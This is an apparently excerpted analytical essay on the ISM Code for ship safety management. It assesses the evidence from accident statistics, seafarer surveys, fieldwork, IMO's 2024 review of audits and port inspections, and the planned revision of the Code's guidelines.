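Suppose serious accidents in the 1998 group fell from 30 to 24 a year per 1,000 ships, while those in the 2002 group fell from 40 to 38. The falls are 6 and 2, so the estimated effect of the Code is 4 fewer accidents a year per 1,000 ships. Anything that made all ships safer by the same amount, such as better satellite navigation, would not change this estimate, and neither would the 2002 group's higher starting rate.

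If general cargo and container ships do not show a similar improvement after the second deadline, in July 2002, the earlier difference probably had another cause.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the Code. Researchers could partly test this by comparing the groups' accident rates before 1998. But the 1999 rules for bulk carriers affected only the 1998 group, as did many of the measures for tankers and ferries. A study would have to adjust for these changes or leave out the ships they affected most. Companies with ships in both groups may also have introduced one safety system for the whole fleet in 1998, which would make the Code's effect look smaller.

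This last problem was probably less serious among small operators. ITIC's *The ISM Code – Episode 2* reports that in February 2002 lawyers at Ince & Co. still found owners of small general cargo ships who knew nothing about the Code. These owners had clearly not adopted it early. But they may have differed from large tanker companies in many other ways, and their accident rates may have been following a different trend.

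An insurer, The Swedish Club, came closest to this test when it examined claims for damage to ships and for owners' liabilities over the four years to June 1999. Marine Link's *ISM Compliant Ships Make Fewer Claims* (1999) reports that both kinds of claim fell by about 30% among ships with the 1998 deadline compared with those that had until 2002. The result is promising, but it covers only one insurer's customers and one year after the deadline, and some claims from that year may have arrived too late to be counted.

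A later Marine Link article describes the Club's finding differently, reporting that in 2000 the ships with the earlier deadline had about 30% fewer claims than the others. A difference in one year is much weaker evidence than a difference in how the two groups' claims changed over time, because the ships with the earlier deadline might always have had fewer claims.

No one appears to have published a full version of the test, with several years of data before and after each deadline. Korea's domestic fleet might allow another such test. Korea applied the Code to domestic merchant ships in stages between July 2002 and July 2004, by cargo and size, and its maritime safety tribunal has published accident statistics since 1983. Mok and colleagues used these records but grouped all the stages into a single period, 1997 to 2004, so their study could not compare ships already under the Code with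 ships not yet under it.

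## What seafarers and managers reported

Loss figures do not establish whether the Code made ships safer, so several researchers asked the people who work under it. Critics in the industry often say it produced little besides paperwork. Interviews and observation can test that claim more directly than accident counts because it concerns how people behave.

### Two surveys with different results

*Managing Safety at Sea* describes a survey that Anderson carried out in 2001 for a doctorate. He distributed more than 70,000 questionnaires through unions, professional bodies and the Mission to Seafarers, whose chaplains took copies onto ships in port. Nearly 3,000 people replied, a response rate of about 4%. They included seafarers, people who worked for ship operators, and outsiders such as pilots, insurers and port inspectors.

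Opinions of the Code varied widely. A Georgian master thought it was the most important step of the new millennium for safety at sea, while a second engineer called it a waste of paper and time. One tanker owner claimed that the Code saved $1 million per ship per year. Most answers fell between these extremes. More than 30% of the seafarers thought accidents and other incidents had fallen significantly since 1998, and about 10% of all respondents were sure they had not fallen at all.

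Answers varied widely by nationality. About 60% of seafarers from the mostly rich countries of the OECD had seen no noticeable reduction in incidents, while more than 60% of those from India and the Far East, mainly the Philippines, had seen a significant reduction. Anderson concluded that most of the Indian and Far Eastern seafarers were sincere and not just polite, because the Code gave them a clear framework for their work. He suspected that many of the early British respondents had retired or moved ashore, and it was unclear whether they had ever sailed under the Code. Some respondents may also have been cautious because they feared for their jobs, although he offered them anonymity.

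IMO's expert group, of which Anderson was a member, ran its own survey in 2005. It received 3,119 replies: 2,959 from seafarers, 89 from office staff, 39 from companies and 32 from governments. The results were much more favourable than Anderson's. Among the seafarers, 95% said the Code had made their ship a safer place to live and work.

Bhattacharya later wrote that between 96% and 99% of 3,109 respondents had found the Code useful and that the experts had rejected the results. In the IMO report, however, figures in that range come only from the roughly 160 companies, governments and office staff who responded, because the seafarers answered other questions. The experts discarded 257 seafarers' forms that showed signs of copying or of somebody directing the answers, but analysed the rest.

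The experts distrusted their sample. The respondents' enthusiasm did not match the experts' own experience of the Code, and they concluded that people who had benefited from it were more likely to reply. Only 32 of the 162 governments they wrote to had answered, and the survey may have missed seafarers who did not read English. Shipping companies had also handed out and collected some of the forms in batches, and seafarers who return a form through their employer have an obvious reason to be positive. The experts therefore treated the results as evidence that the Code can work in companies that support it, though the survey could not show how many companies do.

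### Two well-run tanker companies

The experts thought that a future study would need fieldwork to find people who did not support the Code. Bhattacharya did such fieldwork between 2006 and 2009. He chose two tanker companies with offices in Europe and good reputations, where the Code should have worked if it worked anywhere. Port inspectors detained their ships much less often than average, and both companies carried cargo for major oil companies.

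For his doctoral thesis, *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health*, Bhattacharya (2009) interviewed 20 managers for about an hour each and read their companies' manuals, audit reports and correspondence with ships. He then spent 49 days at sea on four of the companies' ships, where he interviewed 67 seafarers for about 90 minutes each and kept a diary of their daily work. The thesis concentrates on three parts of the safety management system: risk assessment, incident reporting, and audit and review.

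Both companies had their certificates in order. One had two designated persons with two assistants, and the other had one designated person who worked only on ISM audits and certification. The managers thought their safety management system was sound and that crews only had to follow it. They blamed most accidents on seafarers who had not done so. They also wanted strict, uniform procedures because they rarely saw the ships, and because almost everyone on board would be replaced within a few months by people who did not know the ship's recent history.

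The seafarers all dismissed the system's role in keeping them safe and credited their own skill and experience instead. Officers considered the checklists reminders at best and completed them mostly out of habit. One engineer thought the manuals might help someone who did not know the basics or wanted to check the company's policy on a rare task, but should otherwise stay on the shelf.

The managers responded to this resistance with more training and checks. In one programme, senior officers watched junior colleagues at work, compared their behaviour with the procedures and sent notes ashore for analysis. The crews did not object openly, but the managers took their reluctance as further evidence that seafarers did not care about rules.

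Bhattacharya concluded that the Code had failed in both companies because it depends on crews helping to manage risks, and these crews only carried out instructions. His evidence shows more clearly that the crews did not participate than that the ships were unsafe. The four ships had safety records at least as good as their companies' averages, and he found that the crews used their own skills to work safely whatever the manual said. He suggested that less reputable companies probably had worse problems, which is plausible, but he did not study any.

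Lappalainen, Kuronen and Tapaninen reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the ISM Code in the Finnish Shipping Companies*. They interviewed 94 people in 2008 and 2009, including 62 seafarers and 14 managers from seven companies, as well as maritime inspectors, accident investigators and pilots. The interviewees said that seafarers had become more aware of safety, that ships and offices communicated better, and that crews knew more clearly who should do what in an emergency. Seafarers also liked that companies now had to respond to defect reports, which Townsend's managers had often failed to do before the Herald disaster.

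Finnish officers had resisted at first. They felt that they already knew their jobs and that the manuals insulted their professional pride. By the time of the interviews, this resistance had weakened, partly because companies had simplified their documents and younger officers had studied the Code at college.

The two studies may differ because of who took part. Bhattacharya's seafarers came from several regions and worked on short contracts, while nearly all the Finnish interviewees were Finnish citizens, perhaps with more secure jobs. Lappalainen and colleagues did not compare employment terms, so this is only a guess. The methods also differed, and an observer who lives on a ship for weeks is likely to notice forms completed late, which interviewees may not mention.

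The complaint that the Code became paperwork covers at least four separate problems. Seafarers may write records mainly for auditors, procedures may not fit the work, fear of blame may stop people from reporting, and companies may add safety tasks without adding crew.

### Records written for auditors

On all four of Bhattacharya's voyages, officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists, completing some long after the work and falsifying others. One second officer filled in the planning forms for the previous voyage while on watch during the next one. A voyage plan is supposed to make officers think about dangers before they sail, so a plan written afterwards is useful only as a record. Filling in the forms may also have distracted him from keeping a lookout.

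The companies' own auditors encouraged this behaviour. One of them, who was also his company's safety manager, told Bhattacharya that he only checked documents. He asked for the paper that proved a crew had followed a policy, and he attached a photocopy of any faulty checklist to his report. An officer could probably pass this kind of audit by ticking every box without doing the job, but forgetting the form would cause a problem even if the officer had done the job carefully.

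Anderson collected similar stories. A British master who had set up safety systems in five companies said that other companies often asked him to board a ship and tidy up its system just before an audit, which he refused to do. A pilot in Australasia had seen photocopied cards describing a ship's equipment on which the crew had ticked the bow thruster as fully operational, although the ship did not have this propeller, which helps a ship turn in port.

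None of these studies measured how many records were false. Falsification also predates the Code, as the invented draught figures on the Herald show. But the Code requires many more records, so there are more to falsify, and managers who rely on them may wrongly think they know what happens on board.

Defenders reply that managers need records because they cannot watch a ship at sea. They can also point out that an auditor who only reads documents is auditing badly, since the classification societies' procedures also call for interviews and observation. Many seafarers find audits useful. In IMO's survey, 92% called internal audits effective and 90% said the same of external ones, though the sample probably made the Code look better than it is. Finnish seafarers also said that outside auditors noticed problems the crew had missed, which the company then had to correct.

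These replies show that audits can help, but they do not show that auditors can usually tell a true record from a false one. The Finnish interviews give some reason to doubt that they can. Seafarers said the results depended too much on the individual inspector, and the inspectors agreed. One interviewee said his company's management cared only about passing audits and keeping its certificates valid.

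### Procedures that do not fit the work

A chief officer complained to Bhattacharya that the manual listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everybody knew, but didn't explain what to do when something went wrong, even though that happened every day. Other seafarers said the procedures were too general because managers had written a single set for the whole fleet.

Engineers on one of the ships used a different manual, which they updated themselves. It listed the hazards engineers had met in past maintenance jobs and gave step-by-step instructions with diagrams of that ship's machinery and pipes. It was older than the current managers' contract to run the ship and was not part of the official system. It had most of the features that the Code's supporters want, because people who knew the work had identified the risks and kept the instructions up to date.

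Some companies did not write their own procedures. One officer told Anderson that many companies copied another company's manual and sometimes forgot to remove the other company's name. A port inspector boarded a bulk carrier whose manual also covered tankers and ro-ro ships. Buying or copying a manual is cheaper for a company than studying its own risks, but the company then skips the planning that management-based regulation is meant to produce.

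Finnish interviewees also complained that manuals were too detailed, did not match what crews did and left no room for common sense. If the official method does not work on a particular ship, even a conscientious officer may sign a form that misdescribes the work, because following the method would mean doing the job badly. Mismatched procedures therefore probably cause some of the false records.

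Standard procedures also have advantages. The Finnish interviewees said that uniform instructions helped new crew learn their duties and made it easier to move between ships. An inexperienced officer may need the basic steps that a chief officer finds insulting. In IMO's survey, 89% of seafarers said that all or most of their documents were useful, and only 2% said that few were.

Companies can reduce the mismatch without changing the Code, which does not require one manual for a whole fleet. Some Finnish companies had already simplified their documents and found that crews used them more. In IMO's survey, companies and office staff recommended that seafarers help write the manuals. The engineers' handbook suggests that this can work, although a company using such handbooks would have to keep a different one up to date for every ship.

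### Why seafarers did not report mistakes

The Code relies on reports of accidents and near misses to correct its failures. In Anderson's survey, almost all the seafarers first said people reported most or all accidents, and a majority said their company had a "no-blame" culture. But later in the questionnaire, nearly half said they were reluctant to report even accidents. Almost two-thirds of ship operators thought seafarers would be reluctant, and about 90% of the outside respondents agreed.

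The seafarers' main reasons for being reluctant were lack of time and fear of losing their jobs or harming their careers. Few worried about prosecution. Anderson admitted that his questions were perhaps leading, and many people said they were not reluctant but then chose reasons for reluctance. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but the gap between the two sets of answers suggests that people first described the official policy and then their own behaviour.

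One chief mate told Anderson about a near miss on his ship. A gas meter failed, and experienced men climbed about ten feet into a cargo tank that was unsafe to enter. They noticed the smell and got out unharmed. The crew discussed the incident at a safety meeting, as they should have, and someone then reported it anonymously to the US Coast Guard, which sent the mate a warning letter. He said his company gave him no support and demoted him. This is only his account, but colleagues who saw how he was treated would have had good reason to keep quiet about the next near miss.

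Both companies Bhattacharya studied promised not to blame people who reported incidents. However, their forms included a question about whether the crew had ignored regulations to finish a job, and the suggested root causes included lack of ability, lack of knowledge and failure to follow rules. Many managers admitted they did not follow the policy. One designated person said it was "too idealistic" to ignore a crew member who was at fault. The most common finding on all four ships was that seafarers of every rank and nationality feared blame. A chief officer said he and his colleagues reported an incident only if it damaged something or injured someone.

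Short contracts made this fear worse, because a company could get rid of a seafarer who caused trouble by not hiring him again. Ratings, the seafarers below officer rank, were the most exposed because there were about as many of them as jobs, while officers were slightly scarce. One rating with two children at university said he avoided talking too much in case it led to a bad remark in his appraisal. A superintendent had noticed that ratings sat quietly in safety meetings and wondered whether the cause was poor English, lack of training or their national character.

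Lappalainen and colleagues also found poor reporting in Finland, so insecure work cannot be the whole explanation. Crews on some ships there sent in only one to three reports a year, while others sent 20 to 30. Interviewees mentioned embarrassment, loyalty to shipmates, and masters who thought no incidents should happen on their ships. One said people found it much easier to report a near miss if a foreign ship had caused it. Some crews discussed their mistakes and fixed the problem without writing anything down, which can protect their own ship but leaves crews on other ships unable to learn from it.

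Defenders can point to evidence that reporting has improved. In IMO's survey, 96% of seafarers said that they were encouraged to report incidents and unsafe practices, and 90% of office staff thought that people could report without fear of punishment. Thirty-one companies also gave figures for the average number of reports per ship:

| Time | Accidents | Hazardous occurrences | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
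| One year before the Code | 1.44 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| One year after | 3.23 | 2.54 | 0.87 |
| Four years after | 5.15 | 1.57 | 2.24 |
| Six years after | 3.52 | 1.24 | 3.25 |

Most of the early rise in recorded accidents probably came from better reporting, since the Code is unlikely to have made ships more than three times as dangerous in four years. Reports of near misses increased more than thirteenfold, but even after six years these companies recorded slightly fewer near misses than accidents. Near misses are normally far more common than accidents, so crews were probably still not reporting most of them. The companies were also volunteers from a group that tended to favour the Code.

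The survey answers are more compatible with Bhattacharya's findings than they seem, because a company can sincerely encourage its crews to report while penalizing them for it through its hiring practices. Anderson and the Finnish inspectors therefore both distrusted ships that reported very little, and the inspectors thought the ships with the most reports were the safest. Rewarding the number of reports does not solve the problem, since some Finnish interviewees thought such a scheme had led people to report too much.

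The Code calls for reports but does not regulate the employment contracts of the people who write them. Bhattacharya recommended more secure employment, and he welcomed the Maritime Labour Convention, a treaty on seafarers' working conditions, because it lets seafarers complain to inspectors in confidence. Confidential complaints would give them a safer way to raise serious concerns, but the company would not necessarily hear about small mistakes it could learn from.

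### More work for the same crew

Some of the evidence that companies added tasks without adding crew comes from the Code's supporters. The companies in IMO's survey had created an average of 2.5 posts ashore to handle the Code, but most had added nobody on board. Three-quarters of the office staff said the safety management system had not increased the number of crew. This meant more work in the same day for officers who already worked long hours, but the experts' report listed the finding as good news because it meant the Code had not put too much financial pressure on companies.

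A second mate on a small tanker told Anderson that the Code had increased the number of superintendents ashore while crews stayed the same or shrank. He pointed out that a small ship on short voyages still needs people on duty 24 hours a day. A chief officer also told Anderson that minor accidents and near misses often happened at the busiest times, when writing a report was the lowest priority. Workload can therefore reduce reporting even on a ship where nobody fears blame.

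None of these studies measured how long crews spent on paperwork before and after the Code, so they cannot show how much work it added. The Code was also only one source of forms. The British officers who wrote to Anderson also complained about oil company inspections, port inspections and quality standards, and IMO's experts wanted companies to combine their ISM documents with those for a newer code on ship security. Tanker crews like those Bhattacharya observed may have had more paperwork than most.

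Supporters of the Code argue that companies could use much less paper. Anderson thought that a system could run on computers, and companies in IMO's survey wanted simpler procedures and better use of technology. Software can save an officer from copying the same details onto three forms, but it can also make it easier for the office to ask for more forms. It does not help with tasks that need a person, such as staying at the hatch while others work in a tank.

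The companies in IMO's survey ranked the time the Code took as the main problem with it, ahead of complexity and cost.

### Is the Code or the company at fault?

Most of the Finnish interviewees thought that the Code had no serious defects but that companies had applied it badly. Anderson similarly argued that because the Code is identical for every ship, it cannot explain why some companies reported excellent results while others had systems that would never work. He thought people should ask whether a particular company's system worked, not whether the Code did.

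This argument explains the differences between companies, but the Code or its enforcement is still at least partly responsible if companies can comply while their officers falsify forms and hide near misses. Bhattacharya's two companies held valid certificates, employed qualified managers and did more than the rules required, and their auditors accepted a system in which this happened.

The argument also does not show whether the Code changed the companies that most needed to. A British pilot told Anderson that such companies were unlikely to enter into its spirit and would treat it as one more obstacle to get around. Brian Orrell of the British officers' union NUMAST said in 2002 that the Code had merely confirmed that good ships were good, mediocre ships mediocre and bad ships bad. An insurer said that the best companies had only had to write down what they already did.

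The surveys and interviews contain only limited evidence on whether the Code improved companies or merely certified good ones. Of the 39 companies that answered IMO, 36% already had a safety management system before the Code, 41% had something similar and 23% had neither. Comparing the last group with the first would have helped, but the experts did not publish separate results for them. The Finnish interviews offer somewhat better evidence, because people there described attitudes that had changed over a decade. But the inspectors said that the companies whose managers still cared too little about safety were typically small, with few staff and too little expertise.

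## The 2024 IMO study and the revision that followed

Most of the surveys and interviews described so far date from the Code's first decade or so in force. In 2023 IMO's Secretariat, its permanent staff, commissioned a new study, which IMO published in September 2024. It combined interviews and a survey with accident reports, audit records and port inspections. Governments drew on the study in 2025 when they decided to revise IMO's guidelines on the Code, though not yet the Code itself.

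Michelle Grech, an engineer at the Australian Maritime Safety Authority who specialises in fatigue and workload at sea, led the four-person panel that wrote the report. The other members were Margareta Lützhöft, a professor and former ship's officer; Birgit Pauksztat, a sociologist who studies seafarers; and Jörgen Zachau, a captain who investigates accidents for the Swedish government. The Secretariat added a notice that the conclusions did not represent its views or those of IMO's member states.

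| Evidence | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, April and May 2024 | 30, from 51 invitations | 13 were with companies or their associations, three with seafarers' organizations |
| Online survey of seafarers, October 2023 to January 2024 | 1,501 responses | The panel analysed one question, which 273 people answered |
| Reports on accidents since 2010 | 65 | The search selected reports that mentioned safety management |
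| Audit records, 2019 to 2023 | Six classification societies and one flag state | Each kept its records differently |
| Port inspections, 2013 to 2023 | About 317,000, from the Tokyo MoU | One region, and the recording categories changed |

The survey question was which parts of the Code needed "improvement or revision", so seafarers with no complaint had little reason to answer it. Of the 273 who did, 125 described problems with the safety management system (SMS) or with how their ship applied the Code. That is 46% of those who answered and 8% of everyone who took the survey, but neither figure is a good estimate for seafarers in general. Almost all of the 273 were officers, and a third were masters, so the answers also provide little evidence about the ratings whom Bhattacharya had found most afraid to speak.

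### Accidents chosen for their link to safety management

The panel took its accident reports from IMO's casualty database, choosing those in which the description of the accident or the lessons learned contained the phrase "International Safety Management" or "Safety Management System". Sixty-two reports met this criterion, and the panel later added three. Forty of the 65 concerned bulk carriers or general cargo ships.

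According to IMO's panel, the SMS contributed to the accident in 53 of the 65 cases. This share can't be taken as the rate for accidents in general, because an investigator who thinks a company's system played no part has little reason to mention it, and the search would leave out most such reports. Even if management failures contributed to only one in ten accidents worldwide, they could still be a factor in 80% of the accidents found by searching for reports that discuss them.

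The reports are more useful for showing how safety systems fail. People did not follow written procedures in 26 cases, while a written procedure was missing in 11. Risk assessment or analysis was lacking in 22, and the crew had no common language in four. A report could appear in several categories. The panel also stated that 94% of the reports showed a system that was incomplete or not fully implemented. It seems to have added two categories, of 31 and 30 reports, to get this figure, which would count any report in both twice.

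One ship had an alarm that sounds if the officer on watch stops responding. Company rules prohibited leaving its key in the device, but the crew left it there, so anyone could switch the alarm off. The officers still recorded every day that the alarm was in use, the same kind of false record as the invented draught figures on the Herald. The analyst thought an auditor who looked for the key and talked to the crew would have discovered this.

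In another case, an officer went out to the side of the bridge for a cigarette and did not come back. He had presumably fallen overboard. The analyst counted the SMS as a contributing factor because it had no safety procedure for walking on deck. With such a broad definition, an analyst could count the SMS as a factor in almost any accident, and a company that tried to close every such gap would produce the long manuals that seafarers complain about.

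The panel also asked whether an inspection before the accident could have found the fault. The answer was yes in 37 cases and maybe or probably in another 13. The two analysts had long experience of accident investigation, but they already knew what had gone wrong on each ship and where to look. An auditor who boards for a day has to choose a few records and procedures from hundreds. The panel acknowledged that a different analyst might have reached different conclusions.

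The panel later cited the same 50 cases as evidence that certification audits miss failures. The cases support this only in part, because the analysts judged whether someone could have found the fault, not whether an auditor had looked for it and missed it. Still, an auditor could have noticed some of the faults without hindsight, provided that the crew behaved normally during the audit. On one ship, passengers slept in their trucks on the car deck, although the SMS prohibited it. On another, some officers did not hold licences that the flag state accepted.

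### Why some auditors find five times as much as others

Five of the classification societies told the panel how many audits they had carried out between 2019 and 2023 and how many of those had led to at least one non-conformity. The flag state gave the same information for audits that eight unnamed organizations had done on its behalf. Some of these audits may also be counted in the societies' figures. IMO did not name the societies.

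| Auditing body | Company audits | Share with non-conformities | Ship audits | Share with non-conformities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 3,980 | 9.1% | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| Society B | 895 | 50.1% | 7,715 | 45.8% |
| Society C | 3,585 | 19.2% | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| Society D | 2,617 | 21.4% | 8,090 | 20.3% |
| Society F | 5,063 | 26.1% | 21,696 | 24.2% |
| Flag state | 1,794 | 30.2% | 5,579 | 25.1% |

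Chance cannot explain the gap between A and B, because each group had thousands of audits. The explanation least favorable to A is that it is lenient because companies choose and pay their auditors. Nearly all the groups the panel interviewed thought this arrangement put societies at risk of a conflict of interest.

But A may have better clients. If careful owners prefer A, perhaps because its reputation impresses insurers, A's auditors would find fewer problems even if they were strict. The societies may also grade findings differently. The panel excluded observations, the mildest grade, so if A's auditors record a small fault as an observation and B's record it as a non-conformity, A will look more lenient even though both noticed the fault. On ships where they recorded any non-conformities, A's and B's auditors both recorded about two on average. The difference is therefore in how often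 an audit produces any formal finding.

Port inspections could help distinguish these explanations. If A's ships do as well in port as its audits suggest, its clients are probably better. If they do no better than B's, A's auditors are probably missing or downgrading faults. The panel could not make this comparison because most audit records lacked the ships' identification numbers. The societies hold those numbers, so a flag state or IMO could ask for them.

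In the audit records, maintenance accounted for 31.6% of the non-conformities that five societies found on ships, the master's authority for 2.3%, and the designated person ashore (DPA) for 0.2%. Yet some of the people the panel interviewed or surveyed described masters whose authority existed only on paper and DPAs who had little power to change anything. The panel thought such problems were probably hard to detect in an audit. An auditor can see a rusty valve but may find no record that a master gave in to the office's pressure to sail.

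The five societies recorded 1,499 major non-conformities on ships, about 6% of their shipboard findings, and 150 in company offices. Almost half of those in offices came under the Code's general section, which includes risk assessment. Yet one flag state official told the panel that he had never seen a recognized organization record a major non-conformity.

### Fewer deficiencies in port, but more detentions

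The Tokyo MoU's figures appear to point in two directions. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of inspections that found deficiencies under the ISM Code fell by almost half. But the share of those ships that inspectors detained rose from 24.8% to 37.6%. IMO's panel published the figures for each year, some of which appear here:

| Year | All inspections | Inspections with ISM deficiencies | Ships among these detained | Share detained |
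|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 31,018 | 2,329 | 577 | 24.8% |
| 2016 | 31,678 | 1,772 | 423 | 23.9% |
| 2019 | 31,372 | 1,241 | 313 | 25.2% |
| 2021 | 22,732 | 792 | 212 | 26.8% |
| 2022 | 24,894 | 909 | 329 | 36.2% |
| 2023 | 30,887 | 1,190 | 447 | 37.6% |

Inspectors found at least one deficiency on about 61% of ships in both 2013 and 2023. The total number of deficiencies fell by a fifth, much less than ISM deficiencies did. If the fall in ISM deficiencies meant that companies were managing their ships better, the share of ships with deficiencies of any kind should also have fallen.

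Inspectors may instead have become more selective. If they once added an ISM deficiency to many ordinary faults and now do so only when the faults are serious, the number of ISM cases would fall and a larger share of them would involve detention, even if the ships had not changed. This explanation fits the long decline better than improved management does.

Among inspections in the Tokyo region that found any fault, the share that recorded ISM deficiencies fell from 12.4% in 2013 to 6.3% in 2023. Some companies told the panel the opposite. One representative described a "very big increase" in inspectors who label ordinary defects as failures of the ISM Code, which may be true in some ports but not across the region.

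The rise in detentions looks more like a single jump in the yearly figures than the trend the panel described as continuing through the pandemic. The share stayed between 23% and 27% from 2013 to 2021 and then rose by more than nine percentage points in one year. In the same year, inspectors began to use a new category for deficiencies that involve several parts of the Code, and it immediately accounted for 41% of ISM deficiencies. It mostly replaced a category called "other", and renaming a category would not by itself lead inspectors to detain more ships. But both changes could have come from new instructions to inspectors. The panel did not discuss whether the two changes were connected.

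Ships may also have been in worse repair after the pandemic. Maintenance-related ISM deficiencies tripled from 143 in 2021 to 427 in 2023, while inspections rose by only about a third. ABS's *Brief* (2026), the classification society's summary of a later IMO meeting, reports that maintenance-related detentions had nearly doubled. Poor maintenance could account for some of the jump, but the published data cannot show how much.

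### What the Code's users valued

Most groups the panel interviewed thought the Code had raised safety standards and helped companies understand safety culture. Several described a change in the relationship between ship and office. One company representative recalled that before the Code, people ashore took little responsibility for what happened on board. Another company representative and a classification society valued the Code because "finally someone visits and audits the managers", which no outsider had done at Townsend before the Herald disaster.

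Nine seafarers also praised the Code in their survey answers, although the question asked only for faults. One wrote that it had greatly improved work and life on board.

Companies particularly liked the Code's flexibility. One feared that if governments reopened the text, some would add prescriptive rules on risks and procedures, which companies would follow instead of thinking for themselves. Another said the duty to assess risks was the best clause in the Code because it clearly makes the owner responsible.

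Companies have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but auditors saw the flexibility as both a strength and a weakness. An interviewee from a classification society called the Code a "double-edged sword", because a good company can turn its loose wording into a useful tool while a poor one can use it to do very little.

These opinions come from people who have worked with the Code for years, and they match what Finnish seafarers said 15 years earlier. They do not show how many accidents the Code prevented.

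### Owners, auditors and crews

Many complaints in the 2024 study repeat those Anderson, Bhattacharya and Lappalainen had collected. Seafarers described duplicated forms, procedures that did not match the work and managers who blamed the crew. One cited a 29-page form for familiarising new crew with the ship. Some companies had set a target of zero non-conformities, which gave masters a reason to argue with the auditor about every finding. The study adds more on the organizations around the ship.

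The Code is written for companies that run their own ships. Today a ship manager often holds the Document of Compliance, while the owner controls the budget and one or more agencies recruit the crew. One seafarer said that a manager can be responsible for safety but still have to wait for the owner to pay for spare parts. A flag state official described auditing companies where the person in charge of the SMS had no access to the technical files or crew records because other firms kept them. Half of the groups interviewed thought such arrangements made the Code less effective.

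Most groups criticised the way recognized organizations carry out audits. Auditors often combined several inspections in one visit and spent too little time on safety management. Many did not watch a drill, because neither IMO nor the classification societies' association requires it. Some continued to audit ships remotely after the pandemic. One company representative said that the company's ships had passed flag state audits with no findings, and that port inspectors or oil companies then found 20 faults within weeks.

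One society told the panel that it could not lengthen its audits on its own, because competitors would take advantage. A minimum length set by IMO would remove that disadvantage by applying to every society, but it would not ensure that auditors used the time well.

Supervision by flag states was uneven. One classification society said some flag states visited it every year and others never did. Flag state officials replied that they audit such organizations, study their results and can suspend poor performers. One flag state with a very large fleet said it could never cover all its ships without them.

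All the groups thought official minimum crew numbers were often too low. A flag state approves a minimum for each ship, usually after the company proposes one, and several interviewees said owners look for flags that will accept a small crew. Port inspectors can do little about this, because they normally still have to accept a crew that matches the flag state's document, as under the 1982 Paris agreement. Several companies said they always carried more crew than the minimum. The panel took this as an admission that the minimum is inadequate, although it might equally show that the minimum was never meant to be the normal number.

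In July 2024 IMO and the Australian Maritime Safety Authority held a workshop in Brisbane on how well the Code was working, and the panel received the results. The 30 participants, who included ship managers, seafarers and officials, agreed unanimously that general cargo ships struggle to maintain their equipment with so few people. This may partly explain why maintenance problems are the most common finding in both audits and port inspections.

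Low crew numbers also encourage false records. Fourteen seafarers mentioned falsification in the survey, and some said it was done to hide illegal working hours. IMO's panel cites a comparison by Bhatia and colleagues. In a campaign of port inspections, at least 90% of ships appeared to comply with the rules on work and rest, but in a survey of 4,860 seafarers, reported compliance was between 11.7% and 16.1%. The two methods may not measure the same thing, since an inspector checks recent records while a seafarer may remember any breach. Tired seafarers may also have been more likely to reply. But only a very large bias could explain the whole gap, and inspectors who rely on written records of rest probably miss most violations.

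### What the panel recommended

The panel made six recommendations, and only one of them is to amend the Code itself.

| What IMO should change | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on implementing the Code | Involve seafarers in writing the SMS; explain how to assess risks; audit ships in person and watch a drill; set time frames for audits; supervise recognized organizations more closely |
| Guidelines for port inspectors | Record ISM deficiencies consistently; help inspectors to judge whether a crew is too small |
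| The Code | Redefine "Company"; oblige owners to provide enough resources; protect masters who report breaches; create a complaints procedure; make safety culture an objective |
| Rules on crew numbers and rest | Review them together, and require a risk assessment to decide how many people a ship needs |
| Training | Teach decision-making, communication and the investigation of incidents |
| Shared information | Make lessons from accidents easier for companies to find and use |

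One proposal for the Code would require owners to provide resources, to address the split between the manager who is responsible and the owner who pays. The proposed complaints procedure would let people report breaches of the Code to the authorities, as seafarers can already do with breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention. The panel also wanted companies to manage change formally, by assessing the risks of new equipment or a reorganization before introducing it.

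The panel suggested that flag states use one organization to audit safety management and another to survey the ship. A classification society could then audit management strictly without risking its income from hull surveys. Some interviewees objected that a single organization knows the ship better, but the panel thought the advantages of separation far outweighed this. One flag state had allowed this separation for 20 years and considered it effective. However, the company would presumably still choose and pay both organizations, so a strict auditor could lose a client.

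For continuous improvement, the panel looked to voluntary standards such as ISO 9001, on quality management. It relied partly on Pantouvakis and Karakasnaki's survey of 163 Greek shipping companies, in which those with ISO certificates applied the Code more effectively. But companies that volunteer for an extra standard may already have been better managed, so the result does not show that ISO 9001 would improve a company reluctant to adopt it.

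Some of the proposals also conflict. Seafarers wanted fewer forms and simpler manuals, but guidance on risk assessment, the management of change, occupational health and safety culture could easily lead companies to add a chapter on each. The panel tried to prevent this by asking that procedures be specific to the ship and easy to use. But an auditor can more easily check that a chapter exists than that it is usable, so companies may still decide that a longer manual is safer in an audit.

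### New guidelines by 2028

In 2023, Norway proposed a comprehensive review of both the Code and its guidelines. The Maritime Safety Committee chose a narrower task in June 2025. According to IMO's *MSC 110th session*, the committee agreed to revise the two sets of guidelines on implementing the Code, one for flag states and one for companies, by 2028. It gave the work to its sub-committee on implementation, with help from the sub-committee on training and crew.

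The committee also wanted the new guidelines to cover violence and harassment on board, including sexual assault. Companies would have policies for preventing and reporting it, and would care for victims and protect them from retaliation. A joint working group of IMO and the International Labour Organization had developed these recommendations. The committee scheduled a separate analysis in 2026 and 2027 of the rules on fatigue, working hours and crew numbers.

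The guidelines are not binding as the Code is. They can recommend that auditors stay longer and watch a drill, and a flag state can require this of the organizations that work for it. They cannot impose a new legal duty on shipowners, and they would be a weak basis for protecting a master from dismissal. They still have some influence on companies, because the Code requires an SMS to take IMO's recommendations into account.

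The sub-committee began the revision at its meeting of 20 to 24 July 2026. It set up a correspondence group, coordinated by India, which works by exchanging documents between meetings. ABS and DNV, both classification societies, give slightly different timetables. ABS expects draft amendments in the summer of 2027, when the sub-committee next meets. DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026) states that the group will report to that meeting but that the drafts are for the following one.

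Remote audits may become a point of dispute. The panel wanted IMO to allow them for ships only in exceptional circumstances, and most groups it interviewed were concerned about them. But the Indian Register of Shipping's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments (III)* (2026) lists "facilitate remote audits" among the aims of the amendments, along with better oversight and support for digital safety systems. The two positions are compatible if remote audits are limited to company offices and their documents, but auditors would see even less of how crews work if ships were also audited remotely.

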